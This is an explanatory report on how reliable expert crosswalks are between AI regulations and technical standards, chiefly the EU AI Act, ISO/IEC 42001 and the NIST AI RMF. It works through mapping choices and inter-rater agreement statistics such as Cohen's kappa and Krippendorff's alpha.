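# Reliability of Expert Crosswalks Between AI Regulations and Technical Standards

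## What is a crosswalk between AI law and technical standards?

A crosswalk is a table that links the provisions of one document to those of another. In AI governance, one document is often a law and the other a technical standard, a voluntary framework or a company's safety policy, though some crosswalks link two voluntary documents. Companies, auditors and regulators use these tables to argue that work done for one document also counts toward the other. Each link is an expert's judgment that two provisions correspond, and a second expert working independently might disagree.

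The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts a crosswalk from its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. One row covers Govern 2.2, a framework outcome in which an organisation's staff and partners receive training in AI risk management so that they can do their jobs in line with its policies and agreements. The row matches this outcome to a single entry, "7.2 Competence", and contains nothing else.

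By recording this link, the mapper (the person, team or program that decides which links to include) asserts that Govern 2.2 and clause 7.2 are related, but doesn't specify how. A company could have competent staff without training anyone, by hiring people who already know how to assess AI risk, and training doesn't guarantee that staff can do the work. Govern 2.2 also covers partners, and nothing in the row shows whether clause 7.2 covers people outside the organisation. A company that meets clause 7.2 may therefore have met Govern 2.2 fully, partly or hardly at all.

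Other rows are less clear. Govern 4.3, on testing, identifying incidents and sharing information, has links to nine clauses, and a reader cannot tell whether an organisation needs all nine or only one. Govern 1.7, on retiring AI systems safely, has one link, to "AI system operation and monitoring", which by its title concerns systems that are still running. Manage 2.4, on disengaging or deactivating systems that misbehave, has four links, but none to "AI system operation and monitoring". The mapper may have had good reasons for these choices, but the table has no column for them. The table also contains slips. Item B.3.2 appears in one row as "AI roles and responsibilities" and in another as "Management review inputs", which is the title given elsewhere in the table to clause 9.3.2, so it is unclear which clause the mapper meant. The mapper also worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001,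 not the published standard.

Bare links of this kind are normal. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's approach to mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents, and defines a "concept crosswalk" as a table showing that two concepts are related but not how. The paper points out that a user cannot tell from such a link whether two provisions are equivalent, one helps to achieve the other, one is a component or prerequisite of the other, or they merely overlap. It also observes that the words "mapping" and "crosswalk" are widely used but not consistently defined. This report uses "crosswalk" in a broader sense that includes tables whose links carry a relationship type, such as equal or subset.

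### The documents on either side

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. It imposes extensive duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for these systems. Article 8 sets out the general duty to comply, and the others cover risk management (9), data and data governance (10), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), transparency toward the organisations that deploy the system (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).

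None of these eight articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. Those delays probably explain some of the demand for crosswalks, since companies have had to prepare for legal duties without the standards meant to spell them out.

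ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records through which an organisation governs its AI work. Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that clauses 4 to 10 follow the pattern of other ISO management standards, Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. (Entries beginning with B in the NIST-hosted table refer to this guidance.) Accredited bodies can audit and certify organisations against the standard, typically for three years with annual check-ups. A certificate covers the organisation and does not establish that any particular AI system satisfies the AI Act. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat one as evidence of statutory compliance. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a European edition, EN ISO/IEC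 42001:2026. A European standard creates a presumption that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements it covers only if the standard is harmonised, meaning that the Commission requested it and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The AI RMF is voluntary guidance, and there is no certificate for it. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which divide into categories and then subcategories such as Govern 2.2. NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3.1, on having a demographically diverse team inform decisions about AI risk, looks like a candidate for rewriting. If it changes, every crosswalk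 with a row for it will need to be rechecked.

The Code of Practice concerns a different part of the AI Act, the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those used in chatbots. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. A mapper who links a provider's practices to these duties is therefore working with law already in force, whereas nobody can enforce Articles 8 to 15 for at least a year.

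A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The company chooses the policy's terms and can revise them, so linking the policy to a legal duty connects the company's own commitments to obligations that someone else wrote.

### Who makes crosswalks, and what for

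NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page illustrates the range of publishers. NIST made some of the tables itself, and government bodies in Singapore and Japan supplied others. Microsoft produced the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk with the Govern 2.2 row, and the US standards committee INCITS supplied the crosswalks for several other ISO/IEC standards on AI. Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association contributed one for a Korean guidebook. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, supplied a taxonomy of trustworthiness, and BSA, a software trade association, supplied a table. Only one entry concerns the AI Act, and it dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

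NIST lists a crosswalk only if it maps the AI RMF to a resource that anyone can use online free of charge, reflects the contents of the AI RMF accurately, and does not advertise a product or service. NIST staff check submissions against these conditions before posting them. The agency says that a listing "does not imply NIST endorsement" of the other document, nor that "either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

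Those conditions matter to anyone who cites a crosswalk because it sits on a government website. The accuracy condition covers only the AI RMF side of the table. No condition requires the mapper to explain how they chose the links or to have a second mapper repeat the work. The free-access condition also fits ISO/IEC 42001 poorly, because the standard is for sale. Standards New Zealand's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) page lists the 51-page PDF at NZ$386 before tax. Anyone who wants to check what clause 7.2 requires has to buy the text or find someone who has it.

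Crosswalks serve three purposes, and a wrong link does the least harm in the first, planning. Scarfone and colleagues list questions that organisations bring to a mapping, including how conforming to one standard helps with another and which parts of the second standard remain unaddressed. A compliance team with these questions uses the crosswalk to decide what to read. If a link is wrong, someone reads an irrelevant clause. The team may also find missing links later when it reads the documents in full, which Scarfone and colleagues say users of bare links still have to do.

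Reusing evidence is more demanding. Dhiman gives the example of a bank with a credit-scoring system, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. The bank keeps one set of records (model documentation, bias and performance evaluations, decision logs, and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights) and uses it for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, internal governance and the AI Act. This saves the bank from testing the same model for bias three times. But the bank then produces a record only where its crosswalk shows a need for one, so if a link wrongly marks a legal duty as already satisfied, the bank never creates the record that the duty requires.

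The third use is to claim compliance to a customer, an auditor or an authority, with the links as premises in the argument. Some sellers come close to making this claim without stating it. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* presents certification, which DQS sells, as an increasingly recognised way to demonstrate responsible AI governance "in the context of the EU AI Act". That phrase is weaker than "in compliance with", but a hurried buyer could miss the difference. Dhiman similarly complains that the crosswalks now common among practitioners, which set clauses beside articles in tables, make the documents look largely interchangeable, when one regulates AI systems and the companies responsible for them, another organises the work of managing risk, and another governs an organisation's processes.

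### Agreement and correctness

A crosswalk can be unreliable or invalid, and the two problems are easy to confuse. Reliability is the degree to which independent mappers reach the same judgments. Validity is the degree to which those judgments are legally and technically correct, regardless of whether the mappers agree.

In an invented example, two consultants separately compare Article 9 of the AI Act, titled "Risk management system", with clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, titled "AI risk assessment". Both record the two provisions as equal. They agree perfectly, but both are wrong, because the provisions only overlap. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a given high-risk system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also test the system before it goes on the market,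 against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. An organisation can run a sound risk assessment process, pass its ISO/IEC 42001 audit and still not have done these things for the system it is about to sell. The consultants agreed because both went by the titles, and a third consultant who did the same would have agreed too.

If agreement can be this empty, it may seem odd to measure it at all. The reason is that disagreement carries information even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two mappers each answer yes or no to 100 questions of the form "does meeting this clause satisfy this duty?", and they differ on 30. On each of those 30, one of them must be wrong. Between them they have made at least 30 errors, so at least one of the two has made 15 or more. In general, if two mappers disagree on a share *d* of yes-or-no questions,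 their average error rate is at least *d*/2. No legal expertise is needed to work that out, only two tables made independently. Nothing comparable follows from the 70 answers on which they agree, since they could be wrong together on any number of those. (Some agreement will also arise by luck, which is why statisticians correct for chance.)

The argument holds only if both mappers were judging the same claim and the claim has a right answer. One mapper may record a link because clause 7.2 is useful reading for someone working on Govern 2.2, while another may reject it because meeting the clause does not achieve the outcome. Both can be right, but their judgments look contradictory in a table of bare links. The law may also be unsettled on the point until a court or regulator decides it, in which case the mappers disagree because the text is open, and neither has made a mistake yet. Even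 then, a company that relies on one of the two tables is relying on a contestable reading. It cannot learn this from the table, because the disagreement becomes visible only when someone else repeats the mapping.

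## Where does judgment enter when a crosswalk is made?

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, set out a crosswalk for AI in transport, such as driver assistance and smart traffic signals. They published their rules with the result, so a reader can see where a second mapper might have decided differently. They start from 154 items: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the AI RMF. They call all of these items obligations, although only the 37 from the AI Act are legal duties. They end with 12 "unified controls", each a requirement that merges several items and links back to them. They have not yet tested whether another team would reach the same 12.

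The work has five phases: extracting items from each document, labelling them, comparing them, merging those that match, and deciding what evidence would prove that each merged requirement is met.

### Leaving things out and splitting the rest

Butt and colleagues counted about 45 obligations for high-risk systems in the AI Act. They dropped eight that concern conformity assessment bodies, market surveillance authorities and CE marking (the mark declaring that a product meets EU rules), because no engineering control can meet them. They also dropped ten of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories as context-setting work that comes before any control. For ISO/IEC 42001, they added 17 clauses from the main text to the 38 controls in Annex A.

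The exclusions make sense for an engineering tool, but a lawyer preparing a product for sale would probably keep the CE marking duties. This choice changes the coverage figure. Butt and colleagues report that their controls address 34 of the 37 AI Act items, or 91.9%. If the eight excluded items were counted as unaddressed, coverage would be 34 of about 45, or 76%. Their exclusion rule also proved hard to apply consistently. They list the Govern 1 category among the exclusions, yet their catalogue links Govern 1.3 through 1.5 to the documentation control.

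The mapper must also decide how finely to split each text. Scarfone and colleagues warn against always choosing the finest level, since a document with ten high-level concepts may have 1,000 low-level ones, and few users want that much detail. But the level determines which links are possible. In one worked example, Butt and colleagues treat the first five paragraphs of Article 10, on data governance, as five items. Later they split paragraph 2, assigning points (f) and (g), on bias, to a different control from the rest. A mapper who kept the paragraph whole would have had to pick one control for all of it.

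### Labelling

Each item then gets labels for its subject area, the type of obligation, the kind of evidence it needs, who is responsible, where in the transport system it applies (vehicle, roadside or cloud) and the stage of the system's life. Butt and colleagues use these labels to find matches, so a difference in labelling can cause a link to be missed.

A mapper has to judge how to classify automatic logging, which Article 12 of the Act covers. Butt and colleagues list the logs as evidence for incident response, while Dhiman groups logging with transparency, documentation and records. Both choices are defensible, because logs are records and investigators need them after an incident. But the first leads a mapper to compare Article 12 with ISO/IEC 42001's provisions on improvement and corrective action, and the second leads to a comparison with its provisions on documented information.

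Some labels are harder to defend. Butt and colleagues put Article 9(7) under incident response, although that paragraph only says that testing may take place in real-world conditions. *Mapping Data Governance Requirements* (Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis, 2024) maps Article 10 to ISO/IEC 5259, a family of standards on data quality, and marks each provision as a requirement, a recommendation, a permission or a possibility. Applying those labels to Article 9(7) would have shown that it is a permission rather than a duty.

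### Deciding what matches

Butt and colleagues apply three tests to each candidate pair of items. A pair passes the intent test if both items call for the same action on the same object, with the object drawn from a fixed list that includes the risk register, datasets and suppliers. It passes the evidence test if one document would satisfy an assessor checking either item. The strictness test is whether everyone who satisfies one item also satisfies the other. Butt and colleagues merge every pair that passes the intent test and keep the others separate. If a merged pair fails the evidence test, the merged control needs more than one document.

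Even if the answers to the tests fix the classification "without further judgment", as Butt and colleagues say, answering the tests takes plenty of judgment. For instance, they decide that checking a dataset for completeness and examining it for unfair bias are different actions, because the second is about how the model behaves, so they create two controls. Another mapper could call the bias examination a data quality check, since the provider is examining data. Butt and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they argue that Article 10 is stricter than the ISO data controls, partly because it requires an examination for bias, which they have just moved to the other control.

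When matched items conflict, the stricter one applies, provided that someone inside the deployment can carry it out. For risk assessment, Butt and colleagues rank Article 9 above clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, because the Act requires a continuous process throughout the system's life and the standard relies on a review cycle. By their own definition, however, one item is stricter than another only if everyone who satisfies it also satisfies the other. A provider could manage every risk its system poses to the public and never examine the risks to its own business, which an organisation's management system would normally cover. On that view, meeting one provision does not guarantee meeting the other, so the control should require both.

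The threshold for merging items affects the size of the catalogue. Butt and colleagues reran the merging on the same 154 items. They got 8 controls when items could merge if they shared an object, whatever the action, and 36 when items could merge only within the same document. None of their structural measures favoured 12 controls over 8, so they defend their choice of 12 by arguing that activities with different owners and different timing should stay separate. This is sensible, but another team could prefer 8.

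In the last phase, they attach 20 documents to the controls and report that this is 45.9% fewer than the 37 they estimate a company would write if it handled each framework separately. The reduction would be 39.4% if the estimate were 33 documents and 51.2% if it were 41. Their software also checks that all 154 items reach a control and finds no broken links. They acknowledge that this confirms they encoded their decisions consistently but leaves open whether an expert would agree with them.

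### What a link asserts

Two mappers can agree that a link belongs in the table and still disagree about what it means. Scarfone and colleagues offer four styles of mapping, which differ in how much they record about each link:

- A concept crosswalk consists of bare links, like the NIST-hosted table for ISO/IEC 42001.
- A supportive mapping records that one provision helps to achieve another. The mapper can add whether it is one way of doing so among several, an essential part, or something that must come first. Other labels cover provisions that are identical, equivalent or contrary.
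- A set-theory mapping compares the content of two provisions. The first can be a subset of the second, a superset of it or equal to it, or the two can intersect or have no relationship.
- A structural mapping copies a document's own hierarchy, such as an article and its paragraphs, and needs no interpretation.

In a set-theory mapping, the mapper must also record a rationale, which states whether the comparison is based on the provisions' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying them out (functional). The rationale can change the answer. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical provisions on managing identities and credentials, one from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and one from its Privacy Framework. The first refers to "users" and the second to "individuals". The provisions intersect when compared by wording. When compared by meaning, they are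 equal if the two words mean the same thing in their own documents, and the first is a subset of the second if users are only some of the individuals. One expert could record both a syntactic and a semantic answer without contradiction, but a table that omitted the rationales would not show that the answers had different bases.

Even when a link is labelled as a subset or an intersection, the two provisions may have much in common or relatively little, as Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) point out in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*. Their paper describes the NIST catalogue that hosts such mappings. The catalogue lets mappers add a score for the strength of a link, but the score is optional and subjective, and NIST prescribes no method for choosing it.

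Another problem is that a match between two provisions may hold in only one direction. If provision A requires everything that provision B requires and more, meeting A guarantees meeting B, but meeting B does not guarantee meeting A. Butt and colleagues treat technical documentation this way. Annex IV of the AI Act prescribes the contents of the file in detail, while clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires documented information in general terms. On their reading, a file that satisfies Annex IV also satisfies clause 7.5, but a file that satisfies clause 7.5 could lack most of what Annex IV requires. A crosswalk row that lists only "Annex IV" and "7.5" does not show which provision guarantees the other.

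The word "subset" adds to the problem because it is used in opposite ways. Scarfone and colleagues compare the content of the provisions, so they call the less demanding one the subset, whereas Butt and colleagues compare the ways of satisfying each provision, so they call the more demanding one the subset. Two mappers who agree completely about Annex IV and clause 7.5 could therefore enter opposite labels if they used different definitions.

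Aiyankovil and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of a mapping within a single paper. They define "completely satisfies" as a relation in which an ISO requirement satisfies one in the Act, which is what a company that meets the standard wants to know. But the link they illustrate runs the other way, with transparency under the Act completely satisfying the ISO requirement for data quality management. That link is also hard to believe, since a provider can be open about a system trained on poor data. Their results table rates almost the same pair as only partially satisfied.

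Two provisions that both link to a third are not necessarily related to each other. Keller and colleagues describe a tool that infers possible links between two documents from their links to a third, and they warn that implementing one provision does not mean implementing the other, even when the relationship is "equal". For example, Article 9 and an AI RMF outcome may overlap with different parts of clause 6.1 and have nothing in common with each other.

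The mapper also has to decide how strong a relationship must be to include it in the table. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table full of tenuous ones loses its value. Mappers who disagree about what counts as strong will still produce tables of different lengths.

### When the documents differ in kind

Dhiman argues that part of the difficulty lies in the documents themselves and that careful mapping cannot remove it. The AI Act governs AI systems, the AI RMF governs the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes. They also differ in legal status and in how they treat risk. Under the Act, a system is high-risk mainly because its intended purpose appears on a list. Users of the AI RMF measure risk in context, and ISO/IEC 42001 treats it as something the organisation should keep reducing. Dhiman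 says that tables that ignore these differences can fail without anyone noticing. The argument is conceptual and nobody has tested it in the field, but mappers can still ask whether each difference makes a link wrong or only partial.

A difference in legal status rarely makes a link wrong by itself. If a lender tests its credit-scoring system against thresholds fixed in advance, the test has happened whether a law or a voluntary standard prompted it. The strength of the wording matters more. A company can conform to a standard while ignoring its recommendations, so when a crosswalk links a "should" in the standard to a "shall" in the law, conformity alone does not show that the company meets the legal requirement. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the same principle to harmonised standards, where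 a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

Links are usually partial because the standard governs an organisation, while the regulation governs a particular system. A company-wide procedure for checking data can produce the records that Article 10 requires, but only if someone applies it to the system in question. It is therefore accurate to say that the standard's provision supports Article 10, but not that the two are equal. A few duties, such as CE marking, have no counterpart in a management system, so the correct entry for them is a blank.

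Dhiman's point about risk combines two issues, how a system is classified and how its risks are managed afterwards. Whether a use appears on the Act's list is a legal question, which a company cannot answer with an internal risk score. It is therefore wrong to link the Act's high-risk category to a company's own "high" rating, and Dhiman sensibly advises recording the two verdicts separately. But the contrast between lists and measurement applies only to classification. Once a system counts as high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to continually identify, estimate and evaluate its risks in use, which is close to the approach Dhiman attributes to the AI RMF.

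The other issue, whose risk counts, does affect Article 9. The JRC observes that international standards work on AI has tended to protect organisations' objectives, whereas the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. A draft European risk-management standard for the Act, which iTeh's *AI Risk Management* page lists as under enquiry since May 2026, makes the same distinction. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

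A partial link between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 9 looks right. By Dhiman's account, the standard requires an impact assessment, in addition to a risk assessment, when a system could strongly affect individuals, groups or society, and Dhiman's table puts Article 9 beside both clause 6.1 and the impact assessment. If a lender assessed only its own exposure to bad loans and fines, it would not have begun to identify the risks to applicants' rights, and linking that assessment to Article 9 would be wrong, not just partial. The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes a similar position on the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, but says that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the system that the Act requires.

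### Article 9 under two rules

The European Commission's text of Article 9 has ten paragraphs. The split below also has ten parts, but they do not match the paragraphs one to one. It leaves out paragraph 3, which limits the risks the article covers, and paragraphs 7 and 10, which give permissions. A different mapper could include them.

Under the loose rule, the mapper records a link if ISO/IEC 42001 has a provision on the same subject that would help a company meet the duty. Under the strict rule, the mapper records a link only if conforming to the provision is always enough to meet the duty for a system that the organisation's management system covers. The ISO entries follow descriptions of the clauses by Butt and colleagues and by Dhiman, so a mapper working from the full standard might decide some rows differently.

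| Part of Article 9 | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9(1): set up, document and maintain a risk management system | Clauses 6.1, 7.5 | Clauses 6.1, 7.5, if 9(1) stands alone |
| 9(2): run it continuously through the system's life, with regular review | Clauses 9, 10 | None: the duty follows one system's life |
| 9(2)(a): identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Clauses 6.1, 8.2; impact assessment | None (close call) |
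| 9(2)(b): estimate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Clauses 6.1, 8.2; impact assessment | None (close call) |
| 9(2)(c): evaluate further risks using post-market monitoring data | Clause 9 | None: the duty depends on the monitoring system in Article 72 |
| 9(2)(d), 9(4): adopt targeted measures, considering how the Act's requirements interact | Clause 8.3 | None: the duty refers to the Act's other requirements |
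| 9(5): ensure that remaining risk is acceptable | Clause 8.3 | None: the duty covers each hazard and the system overall |
| 9(5)(a)–(c): reduce risk by design, mitigate what remains, inform and train deployers | Clause 8.3; controls on user information | None: the duty puts design first |
| 9(6), 9(8): test before sale or first use | Annex A life cycle controls | None: the duty requires metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance |
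| 9(9): consider likely harm to under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Impact assessment | None: the duty singles out under-18s |

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses all ten parts in the loose table, a coverage figure of 100%, but only one in the strict table, or 10%. Two mappers could agree on every fact about both documents and still publish these two figures, because they are answering different questions. A compliance team can use the loose table to see where its existing work will help, and the strict table to see which parts need no further attention.

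Mappers can still disagree under the strict rule. Its only link depends on reading Article 9(1) as a separate duty, but paragraph 2 defines what the Act means by a risk management system. A mapper who reads the two paragraphs together would delete the link and report 0%. The close calls depend on whether an assessment of impacts on individuals, groups and society must cover health, safety and fundamental rights, for both intended use and misuse. A mapper who thinks it must would add two links and report 30%.

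The draft European standard gives an idea of what filling the strict column would take. Its contents list includes separate clauses on criteria for acceptable risk, overall residual risk, the order in which to apply controls, and testing, as well as an annex on how the standard relates to the Act's requirements.

Butt and colleagues' catalogue is closer to the loose table, but it has its own gaps. It cites Article 9(2)(a) to (c) under risk assessment, 9(2)(d) and 9(5) under risk treatment, and 9(7) under incident response. It doesn't cite paragraphs 6, 8 or 9, so a provider that worked only from its Article 9 references would find nothing about children or about testing against thresholds set in advance. The JRC calls testing a key aspect of Article 9.

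## How is agreement between mappers measured?

To measure reliability, researchers give several mappers the same documents and written instructions and have them work separately. They then calculate how often the answers match and how much of the matching could be due to chance. Comparing the loose and strict tables for Article 9 does not measure reliability, because the tables follow different rules. The statistics come mostly from fields where people sort texts or patients into categories. They can also be used on crosswalks, but almost every possible link in a crosswalk is absent, which seriously complicates their use.

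### Why mappers have to work apart

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised alpha, sets out the conditions for a fair test of agreement in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to text-analysis software. He asks that coders work only from identical written instructions and not communicate about the task. If they discuss how to interpret the instructions or settle doubts by consensus, their agreement will be deceptively high.

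If two mappers compare their drafts, resolve the differences and publish one table, their agreement becomes 100%, however much the drafts differed. This score shows that the two could settle their differences, but another pair might have settled them differently. If one mapper was senior to the other, the final table may simply be the senior mapper's draft. A colleague's review of a finished crosswalk has a similar weakness, because accepting an existing link is much easier than finding it independently.

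Discussion can improve the table, but the mappers need to save their separate answers first and calculate the agreement score from those. If the discussion leads them to rewrite the codebook (the written rules for mapping), they should test the new version on provisions they haven't yet discussed.

Shared background is harder to control. Artstein and Poesio warn in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that experts who have worked together for years may agree because they know the project's purpose, not because the instructions are clear. Two consultants from one firm could easily agree for the same reason. Recruiting mappers from different organisations and publishing the qualifications they needed would be a better test. Having a mapper repeat their own crosswalk six months later provides weaker evidence, since it only tests whether one person is consistent.

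### The formulas

An invented law with 10 duties and an invented standard with 20 clauses make 200 possible pairs of duty and clause. Two mappers each link 20 pairs, 10 of which are the same. Each mapper therefore links 10 pairs that the other leaves blank, and neither links the remaining 170.

**Percent agreement** is the share of pairs that the mappers judged alike:

Aₒ = (10 + 170) / 200 = 0.90

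Percent agreement is easy to calculate and explain, but it includes agreement by chance. If each mapper had placed 20 links at random among the 200 pairs, both would have linked about 1% of the pairs (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have left 81% blank (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on about 82%.

**Cohen's kappa** removes this luck:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each mapper kept their own rate of linking but chose the pairs at random. The numerator of κ is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is suitable when two mappers both answer every question and the possible answers have no order, such as yes and no.

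**Weighted kappa** is for two mappers who grade their answers, for instance by scoring the strength of each link from 1 to 4:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Each pair of scores gets a weight, which is zero when the scores are identical and grows as they move apart. Dₒ is the average weight across the items, and Dₑ is the average expected if the two mappers' scores were paired at random. A gap of two steps gets twice the weight of a gap of one under linear weighting, and four times the weight under quadratic weighting.

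**Krippendorff's alpha** has the same form, α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, but it works out the expected disagreement from everyone's answers pooled together. For two mappers answering yes or no, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces it to:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o / (n₀ × n₁)

In the example, n is the total number of answers (400), o is the number of pairs on which the mappers differ (20), n₀ is the number of "no" answers (360) and n₁ is the number of "yes" answers (40). Alpha is about 0.45.

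Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It can be used with any number of mappers, ordered or unordered answers, and missing data. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers judge 12 items, and 7 of the 48 answers are missing. One item has only one answer, so the calculation excludes it and uses the other 40. But this works only if mappers mark missing answers as missing. A blank in a published crosswalk can mean that the mapper rejected the link or never considered it, so mappers in a reliability test should record every "no".

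Kappa and alpha are nearly identical here because both mappers recorded 20 links. They differ more when one mapper records more links than the other. If one records 40 links and the other records 10 of those same 40, kappa is 0.35 and alpha is 0.32. Kappa is higher because its baseline for chance agreement uses each mapper's own rate of recording links, while alpha pools the two rates, so kappa is lowered less by the difference between them. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason. They are promoting Krippendorff's own statistic, but Artstein and Poesio also prefer measures with a pooled baseline for this purpose, though they note that the difference in practice is usually small. A pooled baseline makes sense for crosswalks because a company that buys one table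 doesn't know whether its mapper was generous or strict in recording links.

### Most pairs are empty

A provision in one document is usually related to only a few provisions in the other. Butt and colleagues' 55 items from ISO/IEC 42001 and 37 items from the AI Act make 2,035 possible pairs. If every AI Act item had three links, there would be 111 links, and nearly 95% of the pairs would be unlinked. Most of the unlinked pairs are easy to judge. For example, a mapper without legal training can see that a duty to keep logs has little to do with a clause on the organisation's AI policy. Two mappers can therefore agree on hundreds of easy pairs while disagreeing about every pair that matters.

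The table below adds two variations on the 200-pair example. In one, the mappers each record 20 links but have none in common. In the other, they record the same links as before, but longer documents raise the number of possible pairs to 2,000. The table also includes AC1, a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed for data in which one answer dominates. It uses kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement on yes-or-no questions as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of pairs that the mappers link. When p is 0.1, chance agreement is 0.18, compared with 0.82 for kappa.

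| Measure | 200 pairs, 10 shared links | 200 pairs, no shared links | 2,000 pairs, 10 shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Shared links as a share of all links recorded by either mapper | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the middle column, the two mappers don't agree on any links, yet they have 80% agreement and an AC1 of 0.76. The last column shows that a mapper could easily raise percent agreement from 0.90 to 0.99 by adding irrelevant clauses to the comparison.

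An argument for AC1 is that mappers who leave an obviously unrelated pair blank aren't guessing, so kappa arguably attributes too much of their agreement to luck. A high score would be fair if blanks and links mattered equally, but people use a crosswalk mainly for its links. Artstein and Poesio argue that when one category is very common, the real test of reliability is whether people agree on the rare one. They also show that kappa is then close to the share of one mapper's rare answers that the other mapper also gave, assuming both gave about the same number of rare answers. In the example, this share is 10 out of 20, or 0.50, and kappa is 0.44.

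The same problem appears in real data from a different task. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked language models to judge whether chatbot answers were safe, then translated the answers and checked whether each model's verdicts stayed the same across six languages. One question was whether the chatbot had refused to answer, which it almost never did on requests for things like financial advice. Command-A's verdicts matched 99.89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00, while Gemini's matched 99.88% of the time, with an alpha of 0.86. The percentages are nearly identical, but only Gemini's alpha suggests that it could consistently identify the rare refusals. GPT-4o-Mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, but it has no alpha because it gave the same answer to everything, making the expected disagreement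 zero. They report both figures because alpha can also be misleadingly low when a couple of stray answers are the only variation in the data.

A crosswalk study should also report the overlap among recorded links. In the 200-pair example, each mapper recorded 20 links and they shared 10, so the overlap is 10 of 30 distinct links, or one third. This figure doesn't depend on the number of empty pairs, and it is easy for a compliance team to interpret. If all 30 links are correct, each table is missing a third of them, and if only the shared links are correct, half the links in each table are wrong. Overlap doesn't correct for chance agreement, but with 20 links each among 200 pairs, chance would produce only about two shared links.

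Two mappers can report the same coverage figure without agreeing on the links. Suppose each mapper assigns two links to each of the 10 duties, and only one link per duty is the same for both. Both will report that the standard addresses 100% of the law, although they agree on only a third of the distinct links (10 of 30).

### Splitting, linking, labelling and scoring

A single agreement score for a crosswalk could refer to any of four judgments, and mappers may be good at one and poor at another.

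Mappers first have to split the texts into items. If only one of them divides Article 10(2), their lists of pairs differ, and kappa can't be calculated for their links. The method in Krippendorff's software guide partly solves this by comparing the stretches of text that each mapper marked as relevant, measured by length. This would detect a mapper who left out the CE marking duties. It helps less when both mappers mark the same paragraph but one cuts it into three, so a study should also compare the items themselves. Many researchers would reasonably avoid the problem by giving every mapper a finished list, but the score then covers only part of the work, and two teams starting from the raw texts would probably agree less.

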